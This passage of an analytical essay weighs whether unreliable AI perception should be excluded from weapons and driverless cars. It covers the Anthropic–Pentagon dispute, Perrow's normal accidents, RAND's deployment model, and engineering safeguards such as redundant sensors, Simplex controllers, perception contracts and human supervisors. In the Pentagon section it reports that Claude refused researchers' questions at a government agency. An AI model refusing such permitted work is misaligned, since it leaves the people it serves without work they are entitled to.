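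Her reasons for opposing a ban are harder to reconcile with the moratorium. She argues that the AI in a weapon is the same AI that smart-home devices and flight planners use. That is a reason not to ban the technology, but not a reason to allow it in every function, since smart-home devices could keep their software if weapons couldn't use it. She also mentions that some countries stay out of the Ottawa Convention, the treaty against anti-personnel landmines. If such refusals make a ban on AI weapons impractical, they make her moratorium impractical too.

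Her position on oversight is also unsettled. In 2021 she required significant human oversight of any safety-critical AI, including cars. In her 2026 paper she would apparently let a certified weapon act faster than anyone could supervise it, although in the conclusion she also asks for "meaningful human oversight". She hasn't simply changed her mind, because she cites her own 2019 article in support of certification.

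What counts as oversight is also unclear. Cummings says that all current self-driving is human-assisted, because companies employ remote operators who advise the cars or drive them from a distance. Such an operator can help a car that has stopped and can't proceed, but probably can't brake in time when a car is about to hit somebody. If remote help counts as significant oversight, robotaxis already meet her 2021 condition, and the condition provides little protection against sudden failures.

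She acknowledges that the moratorium would deny developers real-world experience they need, since they probably can't perfect generative AI in simulation alone. She proposes building physical test ranges to solve this problem. But the builders of a range can include only the hazards they think of, and her account of self-driving crashes in California in 2023 gives reason to doubt that this would reveal enough. Developers had anticipated missed detections and bad plans, which caused 17 percent of the crashes. The other 83 percent involved possible false detections or unexpected actions by other people, and she says these problems emerged only after deployment.

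The figure for false detections is uncertain, though. She attributes half of the crashes to them because in those crashes another vehicle struck the self-driving car from behind, but about 30 percent of crashes involving human drivers are also rear-end collisions. The difference is 20 percentage points, which agrees better with her 2025 estimate that false detections cause twice as many crashes as missed ones.

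### Anthropic's exclusion and the Pentagon's reply

A maker can also exclude its own product from a function. Anthropic supplied its language model, Claude, to the US Department of Defense, which the government now also calls the Department of War, but refused to allow two uses. Dario Amodei, who heads the company, explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

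He opposes mass domestic surveillance because it is "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that better software would not remove. He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop, mainly because of reliability. He accepts partially autonomous weapons and says fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", but he considers today's leading AI systems too unreliable to power them and says the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

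This exclusion is tied to the present state of the technology. It resembles Cummings's moratorium, but the condition for ending it is vaguer, because Amodei doesn't say how reliable a model would have to be or how to measure that. He doesn't publish test results either. In an email during the negotiations, he said that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

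The department's replies mostly addressed other premises and who should decide. Two of them challenge premise 4. ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* (2026) reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military didn't want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, thought existing government safeguards should be enough, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

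Michael also objected to ruling out functions in advance. SecurityWeek quotes him describing scenarios he presented to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm. Anthropic offered an exception for each, but he replied that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. He wanted permission for "all lawful use" instead. His objection is a fair criticism of a fixed list of prohibited functions, but it isn't evidence that the model would work in the uses he couldn't foresee.

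Parnell's assurance is also narrower than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Such a weapon involves human judgement but no human in the loop, so it would still fall under Anthropic's exclusion. Cummings overlooks this distinction in her 2025 paper when she says the department insists on a human in the loop for AI weapons.

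On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations and ordered the department to label it a supply-chain risk. Formal designations under two laws followed in March, and Anthropic sued. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, though it said the department was free to choose another supplier.

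In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one under the other law, which does not require a hostile motive. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

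The department had also made an argument for exclusion. Anthropic feared that Claude might attack the wrong target, and the department feared that it might refuse to act, much as a car can brake for nothing or fail to brake. One piece of evidence for the department's fear was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This was probably the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the California court discussed. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

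Premise 4 was also part of the legal dispute, because the department had to show that no less drastic measure would be enough. The California court found nothing in the record about what alternatives the department had considered, but the appeals court was satisfied on this point, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic's refusal alone could not keep language models out of autonomous weapons, because Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms. If their models are no more reliable than Claude, using them instead does not reduce the risk. An exclusion meant to protect the public therefore has to bind every supplier.

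### Perrow's structural argument

An older argument for exclusion concerns how a system's parts interact, so it can apply even when every part is fairly good. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two dangerous properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a disturbance spreads so fast that there is little time or slack to correct it. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident. He called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the system's structure.

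His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these problems was manageable alone, but together they caused part of the reactor core to melt.

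This supports premise 4 in an unusual way, because Perrow thought safeguards could add to the complexity. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. He also thought that operators on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise because such systems are complex, but that this conflicts with the need to follow central instructions immediately because the systems are tightly coupled.

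Perrow argued for giving up only some risky technologies. He compared each one's potential for catastrophe with what would be lost by doing without it, which amounts to applying premise 5. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict marine transport and DNA research, and tolerate and improve others, including chemical plants, aviation and road traffic.

Ordinary driving is a technology to tolerate because a crash kills few people at a time and doesn't usually spread. Driverless cars fit that description less well. Thousands may run the same software and can therefore share a fault, although each car still has to meet the conditions that trigger it. The coupling within each car is tight, since a second's delay in braking can cause a crash.

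A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 looks like the kind of accident Perrow describes. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but struck her, and she fell underneath it. According to Cummings, the software failed to detect her there, and the car moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally a sensible precaution, but here it injured her further because of a combination of events that the designers had evidently not provided for.

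The main reply to Perrow came from research on high-reliability organisations. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These operations seemed both complex and tightly coupled, yet they had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory suggests. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors before they grew. They also found that carrier crews had a way around Perrow's conflict over authority. Crews follow a strict hierarchy in routine work, but during busy flight operations whoever knows most makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

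Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that some of the Berkeley examples weren't tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, is safe partly because controllers keep aircraft far apart, which gives people time to correct mistakes.

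Their point is more useful for cars than the example of the carrier crew. No team can confer during the second or two in which a camera misses a stopped vehicle. But engineers can loosen the coupling by making the car slow down and leave more room when perception is uncertain, as the National Academies recommend. A company can also learn from one crash before the next. Cummings says airlines overcame early problems with automation by sharing accident reports, and that self-driving companies don't share their lessons this way. The Berkeley research therefore gives regulators a reason to judge the operator as well as the software.

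### What it costs to wait

The main objection to premise 5 is that exclusion also leads to deaths, because human drivers keep killing people while regulators wait for better machines. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation developed this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

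In their model, Kalra and Groves assumed that the first cars would arrive in 2020 under the lenient policy and later under the strict ones. They ran hundreds of scenarios, varying how quickly people adopted the cars, what share of driving the cars eventually did and how fast the technology improved. Over about 15 years, the lenient policy saved more lives in nearly all scenarios. Over about 30 years, it saved more in all of them, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

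A simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows where such savings come from. Suppose that 40,000 people die on the roads each year. Driverless cars take over another 2 percent of all driving each year, and they improve steadily from 10 percent safer than people in their first year to 90 percent safer in their tenth. They save 40,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 80 lives in the first year and 40,000 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 7,200 in the tenth, for a total of about 28,000 over the decade. If regulators wait until the cars are 90 percent safer and allow them from year 11, the cars don't save those 28,000 lives. They also save 7,200 fewer lives each year after that, because adoption stays 20 percentage points behind.

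Hardly any of this benefit comes from the cars being 10 percent safer at launch. If they never improved, they would save only 800 lives in the tenth year. The argument for early deployment therefore depends on continued improvement and on the head start in adoption. The calculation also assumes that the cars would improve just as fast without driving on public roads. If they need that driving to improve, waiting would lead to even more deaths.

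One reply is that an early disaster could turn the public against the technology. Suppose that a terrible crash leads governments to ban driverless cars two years after an early launch, and that the cars return only in year 16, five years after the cautious launch would have happened. By the end of year 20, about 28,000 more people would have died than if governments had waited. Without the backlash, launching early would have saved about 100,000 more lives than waiting. On these figures, launching early still saves more lives on average unless the chance of such a backlash is above about 78 percent.

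Actual backlash has been narrower than this. After the Cruise crash, California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, but other companies continued to operate. One bad crash can end a company's robotaxi business without stopping the industry, though the backlash could spread further if many cars with the same software failed at once.

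Another reply is that bystanders haven't consented to the risk. Cummings objects that when states allow experimental cars on public roads, "the public bears the brunt of testing". Someone who buys a car with new software accepts some of the risk, but a pedestrian like Johna Story does not. Supporters of early deployment can answer that pedestrians never consented to drunk or distracted drivers either, and that delay endangers people the technology would have saved. However, many people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to remove an old one, and adding up lives can't settle whether they are right.

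The total can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose pedestrians make up a fifth of road deaths. A fleet that cut other deaths by 20 percent but raised pedestrian deaths by 30 percent would still be 10 percent safer overall, so it would pass the lenient test in RAND's model even though risk had shifted from people inside the cars to people outside them. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the cars to be no more dangerous to any major group of road users. This rule would partly answer the objection about consent without requiring the cars to be nearly perfect, but the regulator would need enough data to measure each group's risk separately.

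RAND's argument is also about driverless cars in general, regardless of their sensors. A rule against relying solely on cameras would still allow driverless cars that combine cameras with radar or lidar. It would lead to more deaths only to the extent that the extra sensors made the cars more expensive, delayed them or reduced their use. Premise 5 should therefore rest on a comparison with what would happen if the technology were excluded. For a camera-based emergency brake in a cheap car, the alternative may be no automatic braking at all, so exclusion could lead to many deaths. For a robotaxi, the alternative may be the same car with another sensor.

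## Safeguards that might make a brittle component usable

Adding a sensor to a robotaxi weakens the case for excluding computer vision only if the sensor prevents crashes when the camera fails. Supporters of safeguards hold that safety is a property of the whole system, so an unreliable part is acceptable if something keeps its failures from causing harm. Airlines fly with engines that sometimes fail because a second engine can carry the aircraft to an airport.

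In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Frueh reports that Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, wants machine learning systems to detect when they are probably making a mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. But each safeguard works only under certain conditions, and a brittle component can fail when those conditions don't hold.

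### Coverage

Coverage, written c, is the chance that a system detects a component's failure and handles it in time. If the component fails dangerously at a rate λ, failures get past the safeguards at a rate λ(1 − c). For example, if a camera system misses a critical obstacle once every 10,000 hours and coverage is 99 percent, one miss per million hours gets through. Reducing that to one per billion hours would require 99.999 percent coverage.

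Such figures are hard to reach because several steps must succeed in a row. Suppose a monitor detects 99 percent of failures, the backup takes over soon enough in 95 percent of those cases, and it then prevents the collision in 98 percent of the timely takeovers. Coverage is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 92 percent, which is lower than the success rate of any single step.

Safeguards can also cause crashes. If a monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, and one needless stop in 10,000 leads to a crash, the monitor adds one crash per million hours. Missed obstacles get through at the same rate in the example with 99 percent coverage. A more sensitive monitor will catch more failures but also cause more needless stops.

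### Limits on where the car drives

A restricted operational design domain reduces λ. Suppose a camera system fails once in 1,000 hours in low sun and once in 100,000 hours otherwise, and low sun makes up 2 percent of driving. It then fails about once in 34,000 hours overall. Keeping the car out of low sun improves this to once in 100,000 hours. If the car recognises low sun only nine times out of ten, the system fails about once in 83,000 hours.

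The maker therefore has to know which conditions cause failures, and something has to keep the car out of them. The software in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 let it drive itself only on roads the company had mapped. But the human operator had to observe the other limits, such as avoiding heavy rain and snow, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation.

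Operating limits also can't exclude hazards that the people who set them overlooked. The Tempe crash happened within the system's limits, at night on a dry, mapped road and at a permitted speed. The software handled a person crossing away from a crosswalk badly, and no limit on weather or speed would have prevented that failure.

### A second kind of sensor

Radar and lidar emit their own radio waves or laser light, so they may still detect a stopped car when low sun has washed out the camera image. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle with probability 0.001, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.001², or one in a million.

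Common-cause failures make this estimate too optimistic. Let β be the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause affecting both. The chance of such a shared failure is βp. Each channel also fails separately with probability (1 − β)p, and both do so together with probability (1 − β)²p². The total is therefore about:

βp + (1 − β)²p²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the result is about 0.00005, roughly fifty times what it would be if the channels failed independently. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so reducing β helps much more than adding a third channel exposed to the same causes, which would barely change the result.

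β depends on the conditions and on what the channels have in common. Dense fog affects both cameras and lidar, but radar much less. Two copies of the same network make the same mistakes on the same image, so their β is 1. Two different networks trained on the same photographs might both fail on an overturned motorcycle.

The formula also assumes that either channel alone can brake the car. This roughly doubles the false alarms, because each sensor contributes its own. A maker could nearly eliminate false alarms by requiring both sensors to detect an obstacle before the car brakes, but a miss by either sensor would then be enough to cause a crash, so the car would miss about twice as many obstacles as with one sensor. The radar would give no protection when glare blinds the camera, because the camera would have to confirm what the radar detects.

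### Monitors and their guarantees

A runtime monitor needs an observable sign that the component is failing, such as saturated pixels, an object that disappears from one image to the next, or a radar echo where the camera detects nothing. Tesla's software for recognising degraded visibility is one such monitor.

Other monitors use the network's own uncertainty. The National Academies describe prediction sets, which replace a single label with a list that contains the correct one with a stated probability. One way to build them is conformal prediction:

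1. Engineers set aside labelled images that the network didn't train on, and record how much confidence the network gave the correct label in each.
2. They find the value that this confidence reaches in 99 percent of the images, say 0.03.
3. In use, the software lists every label with a confidence of at least 0.03.

A clear image might produce only "bicycle", while an unclear one might produce "bicycle", "person" and "pole". The long list could be a signal to slow down.

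The 99 percent guarantee holds only if the new images resemble the ones the engineers set aside, so distribution shift can invalidate it. It is also an average, so it can hold even if the system fails on every overturned motorcycle, just as a low error rate can. The National Academies say that engineers need to calibrate uncertainty to the conditions after deployment. A car can do this for its predictions of how other vehicles will move, since it observes a few seconds later where they went, but it has no prediction to check for a vehicle it never detected.

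Engineers could do without much of this monitoring if they could prove that the network was safe. But the National Academies report that verification methods are "orders of magnitude behind" current perception networks, and researchers still test the methods mostly on small images. The usual proofs also concern simple changes to pixel values, which often can't represent a change in the weather.

### A simple controller that takes over

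If engineers can't verify the complex component, they can verify a simpler one and let it intervene. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this idea, called the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the normal work, while a simple, verified controller can do little more than keep the system safe. A switch gives the simple controller control before the system reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

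When a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the simple controller might do nothing but brake, at 6 metres per second squared. The car then needs 33 metres to stop. If switching controllers takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres, so the switch must begin at least 43 metres from the stopped vehicle. If it does, the car can stop in time whatever the complex controller would have done.

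This version assumes that the switch has the correct distance to the obstacle. If the perception system misses the obstacle, both controllers will work from the same false description and the switch won't operate. Sha and others therefore developed Perception Simplex, which adds a separate detector. The detector uses lidar and a geometric method, without machine learning, and checks only whether something solid is there. Engineers can prove that it detects any object at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method.

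That formula sets a maximum safe speed. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the detector is certain to find an object 0.8 metres tall at up to 60 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from 24 metres per second (54 mph). For an object half a metre tall, the guaranteed range falls to 30 metres and the maximum speed to about 16 metres per second (36 mph). The maker has to decide the minimum obstacle height the guarantee should cover, and a higher minimum allows faster driving.

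Perception Simplex also brakes too often, because the detector can't tell which lane an object is in. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the learned software and the verified layer exchange information. The verified layer can send the location of a missed obstacle to the planner, so the planner can try to find a way around it before the emergency brake operates. The learned lane detector sends the lane boundaries to the verified layer, so the car brakes for obstacles in its own lane but only eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane.

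Using learned outputs in a verified layer normally defeats the layer's purpose. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the learned output comes from a function that neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. They exclude functions that feed into detection because a fault in one could disable both the detector and its backup.

The design was tested in a driving simulator with a learned driving system called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, the system's actions were recorded on an empty road and replayed with an obstacle present. Each version made ten runs with an obstacle in its own lane and ten with one in the next lane.

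| Version | Runs with a collision, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane information added | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The researchers ended each run when the car stopped, so no version completed the route with an obstacle in the car's lane. They tested the link from the verified layer to the planner in another simulator, where the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

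These results show that the emergency brake works under strong assumptions: the sensors all work, the weather is clear, the lane detector is right, and the obstacles are stationary. The guarantee also covers vehicles moving away from the car, which makes it useful on motorways, but it does not cover a person walking across the road.

The assumption about lanes is weaker than it looks, because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent only in the sense that neither uses the other's output. Both use the same sensor data, so glare or fog could disrupt them together. The guarantee doesn't cover that case. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car that misplaces its lane is already unsafe. That is true, but their own formulas show that a double failure is more dangerous when the verified layer borrows the lane information. Suppose a lane fault alone would cause a crash 30 percent of the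 time and a missed obstacle 90 percent of the time, and half of all lane faults corrupt the verified layer. If both faults occur, the chance of a crash is 93 percent with no verified layer, 30 percent with Perception Simplex and about 62 percent with the new design.

### Correcting the perception itself

A car doesn't have to switch controllers if it can allow for its perception system's errors. A perception contract states how large those errors can be. For every true situation x, it gives a set M(x) of outputs that the perception system might produce. The contract must meet two conditions:

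- **Conformance:** the real output always falls within M(x), in every environment that the contract covers.
- **Correctness:** the controller keeps the car safe whichever output in M(x) it receives.

A contract might state that the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead is never more than 10 percent too short or 20 percent too long. The car has only the estimate, not the true distance. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, find all the true situations that could have produced the estimate, then have the controller act on the most dangerous one. Under the example contract, an estimate of 60 metres could mean a true distance of between 50 and 67 metres, so the car drives as if it were 50.

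Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars following another vehicle and keeping to their lane. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With real detectors, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73 percent. Journeys with the correction took on average only 2.8 percent longer than those with perfect perception, so the improvement didn't come from driving much more slowly.

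Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to violations of conformance. They trained another neural network to estimate the contract from about 5,000 examples rather than deriving it from theory. In a separate check, the true situation lay within the estimated set 91.2 percent of the time. The correction therefore relies on a second learned component, which can be brittle too.

The correction's success also depended on the steering method. It worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one method, 12 with another and 6 with the third, although all three used the same detectors. This supports the view that safety depends on the whole system, but it also means a coverage figure for one car may not apply to another with the same camera and software.

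A contract can also go out of date when conditions change. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a model of perception errors still fits. In a simple simulation, an agent moved towards a target whose position it could only estimate. The test gave between 65 and 78 percent confidence that the model fitted in the original conditions. In ten environments with a constant added error, that confidence was zero, and the agent's success rate fell from 100 percent to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent. The test perfectly distinguished the original conditions from the changed ones, but it needed 1,000 trips in each new environment. It may therefore help a company decide whether to launch in another city, but it can't warn the first car that drives into an unfamiliar kind of fog.

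### When the fallback also has to see

Most of these safeguards end by stopping the car safely, which can itself require perception. To pull onto the shoulder, a car must find the shoulder and check that nobody is standing on it. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco failed at this kind of task when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

Stopping in the lane needs less information. A car that loses its vision at 30 metres per second can brake hard and stop in five seconds and 75 metres. If it had already confirmed that the next 75 metres were clear, it can stop on road it has seen, though something could still move into its path before it stops. The car must therefore keep its speed low enough to stop within the distance it has confirmed to be clear. Braking more gently, at 3 metres per second squared, is less likely to surprise the driver behind, but it doubles the stopping distance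 to 150 metres.

A car that stops in its lane also becomes an obstacle, as happened with the two Teslas that other vehicles struck on busy freeways. Whether stopping is safe depends on traffic speed and whether drivers behind can see the car in time. It may be an acceptable last resort on a slow city street, but on a foggy motorway the car may need a separate sensor that can guide it to the shoulder. The maker then has to show that the fog won't disable that sensor as well.

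### What happened in Tempe

The Uber car in Tempe had a limited domain, three kinds of sensor, a procedure for emergencies and a human operator. The NTSB's crash and automation reports show how little protection these safeguards gave. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018 as the car approached at about 45 mph. The entry for 0.2 seconds comes from the article *Blind Spot*.

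| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; the label changes to an unknown object, predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 | The label changes to vehicle, again predicted to stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label alternates several times between vehicle and unknown object |
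| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle, predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | The software predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The label changes to unknown object, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| About 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
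| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors were working, and radar detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away. The fault was in the software that combined the sensors' data. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Data from all three kinds of sensor went through this software, which made it a common cause of failure.

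The emergency procedure then used up most of the remaining time. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, its system suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision completely. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact could have reduced the impact speed to roughly 20 mph, if the brakes had responded almost immediately. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's system was driving.

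The operator was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had weakened this safeguard too. Less than five months earlier, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB also found that Uber rarely checked its recordings of operators to see whether they were paying attention.

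After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and changed the software. It told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This shows the fault was repairable, but a company can always fix its software for a crash that has already happened. A better argument for safeguards is that the failure was detectable at the time, because the label changed repeatedly within about a second and a simple monitor could have slowed the car in response.

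### The driver as a safeguard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for machines. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. One is watching for failures, but even motivated people can't stay attentive to a screen where little happens for much more than half an hour. Another is taking over in an emergency, which requires skills that fade without practice, and operators get less practice as the automation improves.

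Drivers' increased trust can cancel out improvements in the software. If the software fails one-tenth as often as before, but drivers trust it more and the share of failures they don't correct rises from 5 to 50 percent, the number of failures that lead to a crash stays the same.

Drivers supervising an automated car can often fail to intervene even when they are looking at the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation didn't react. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it, so a camera that checks where the driver is looking would not have detected a problem. The drivers had been told about the system's limits and reminded to keep their eyes on the road,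 but those who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

Distracted drivers need time to take over as well. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) found that people in a driving simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. They would probably be faster in an emergency, but even in two seconds a car at motorway speed travels 60 metres.

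The best-known attempt to improve supervision followed a federal investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. NHTSA identified 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. In most of the crashes it analysed, the driver had not braked or steered in time. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the system's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent alerts, additional checks on the driver and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts. In April 2024, after further crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether it was adequate.

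Alerts do influence drivers, but a driver who answers an alert isn't necessarily watching the road. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot over a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within seconds, and fewer warnings escalated over time. But many drivers learned to do other things between warnings and respond just in time. With so few drivers, the exact numbers may not be typical.

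### Help from a distance

Remote assistants usually advise a car that has already stopped, so they don't need to react as quickly as a supervising driver. An assistant deciding whether to let the car cross a line to pass a fallen tree may have a minute to study the images. But the car's software contacts an assistant only when it detects that the car needs help, so it won't alert anyone to an obstacle it has missed with high confidence.

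Remote assistance also has limited capacity. The National Academies cite evidence that human monitoring breaks down as tasks become more complex and each person supervises more robots. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once in ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. On average, these requests keep between three and four assistants busy. If every car asks within the same ten minutes, the company needs 200 assistants.

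In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said its cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and some cars added to the congestion. The cars had stopped, so the main harm was delay, although a blocked road can also hold up an ambulance.

### Which failures get through

Safeguards work best against failures that the system can detect. A monitor can flag a saturated image or a label that keeps changing. A second sensor can detect an obstacle that the camera's software missed, even when the software reports high confidence that the road is clear, but this helps only if the sensor can trigger the brakes by itself.

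A vision network may never have learned to recognise an overturned motorcycle, but a lidar detector based on geometry can detect it without knowing what it is. Lidar can also detect a stopped car that the camera misses in low sun. Premise 4 of the argument for exclusion is therefore often false for large stationary objects, because a safeguard that doesn't share the camera's weakness is available.

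Failures to interpret a scene are harder to catch. If a network confidently reads a red light as green while the road ahead is clear, radar and lidar will show nothing wrong. They also don't help when a police officer signals traffic to stop or a child is about to step off the kerb. A map can confirm permanent stop signs, but not temporary ones. In most other cases, the only check is another learned system or a person, and either may make the same mistake.

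Confident failures can account for most of the risk even if they are uncommon. Suppose they make up a tenth of all failures, and safeguards catch only half of them but 99.9 percent of the rest, which leave a trace. The safeguards would catch about 95 percent of all failures, but 98 percent of those they missed would be confident ones. Improving the monitor for the other failures would make almost no difference. The maker would have to make confident failures rarer, find an independent source of information, or keep the car slow enough that a mistake is unlikely to kill.

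## Driving with cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021, giving up an independent source of information and leaving only the supervising driver to catch what the cameras miss. A driverless Tesla has nobody on board to do that, so it relies on its cameras about as completely as a car on public roads can. Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras with radar and lidar. Both companies have defended their choices in public, and both would lose money if they were wrong.

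### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, but not distance, which the software has to infer from an object's apparent size, its position in the image, or its movement between images. This was slow in the 1990s, when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted two Mercedes saloons with cameras and had them drive on motorways. Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, an essay on the history of self-driving cars, that the software needed several frames to locate another vehicle, which was dangerous when a car suddenly cut in. Current networks can estimate distance from a single image, but only if the object is visible in it.

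Lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its reflection. The distance is half that time multiplied by the speed of light. For a car 60 metres away, the round trip takes 0.4 microseconds. Pulses in many directions give the shape of the surroundings, even where the software can't identify anything. Lidar works in darkness because it supplies its own light. Low sun adds some noise to the measurement but doesn't usually make it unusable.

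Radar does the same with radio waves. Most car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times larger than a fog droplet, so fog barely affects them. Radar also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the frequency rises by about 15,000 cycles per second.

Radar's weakness is its lack of detail. The narrowest angle it can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With an antenna 10 centimetres wide, an object 100 metres away is blurred across about 4 metres, more than the width of a lane. The radar may therefore confuse a stopped car with a roadside sign, and it can't tell them apart by speed because neither is moving. Many carmakers programmed their systems to ignore echoes from stationary objects, which prevented a lot of needless braking but made the radar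 nearly useless for detecting parked vehicles. Newer radars with more antennas resolve more detail.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Brightness and colour in each direction | Distance and shape | Distance and closing speed |
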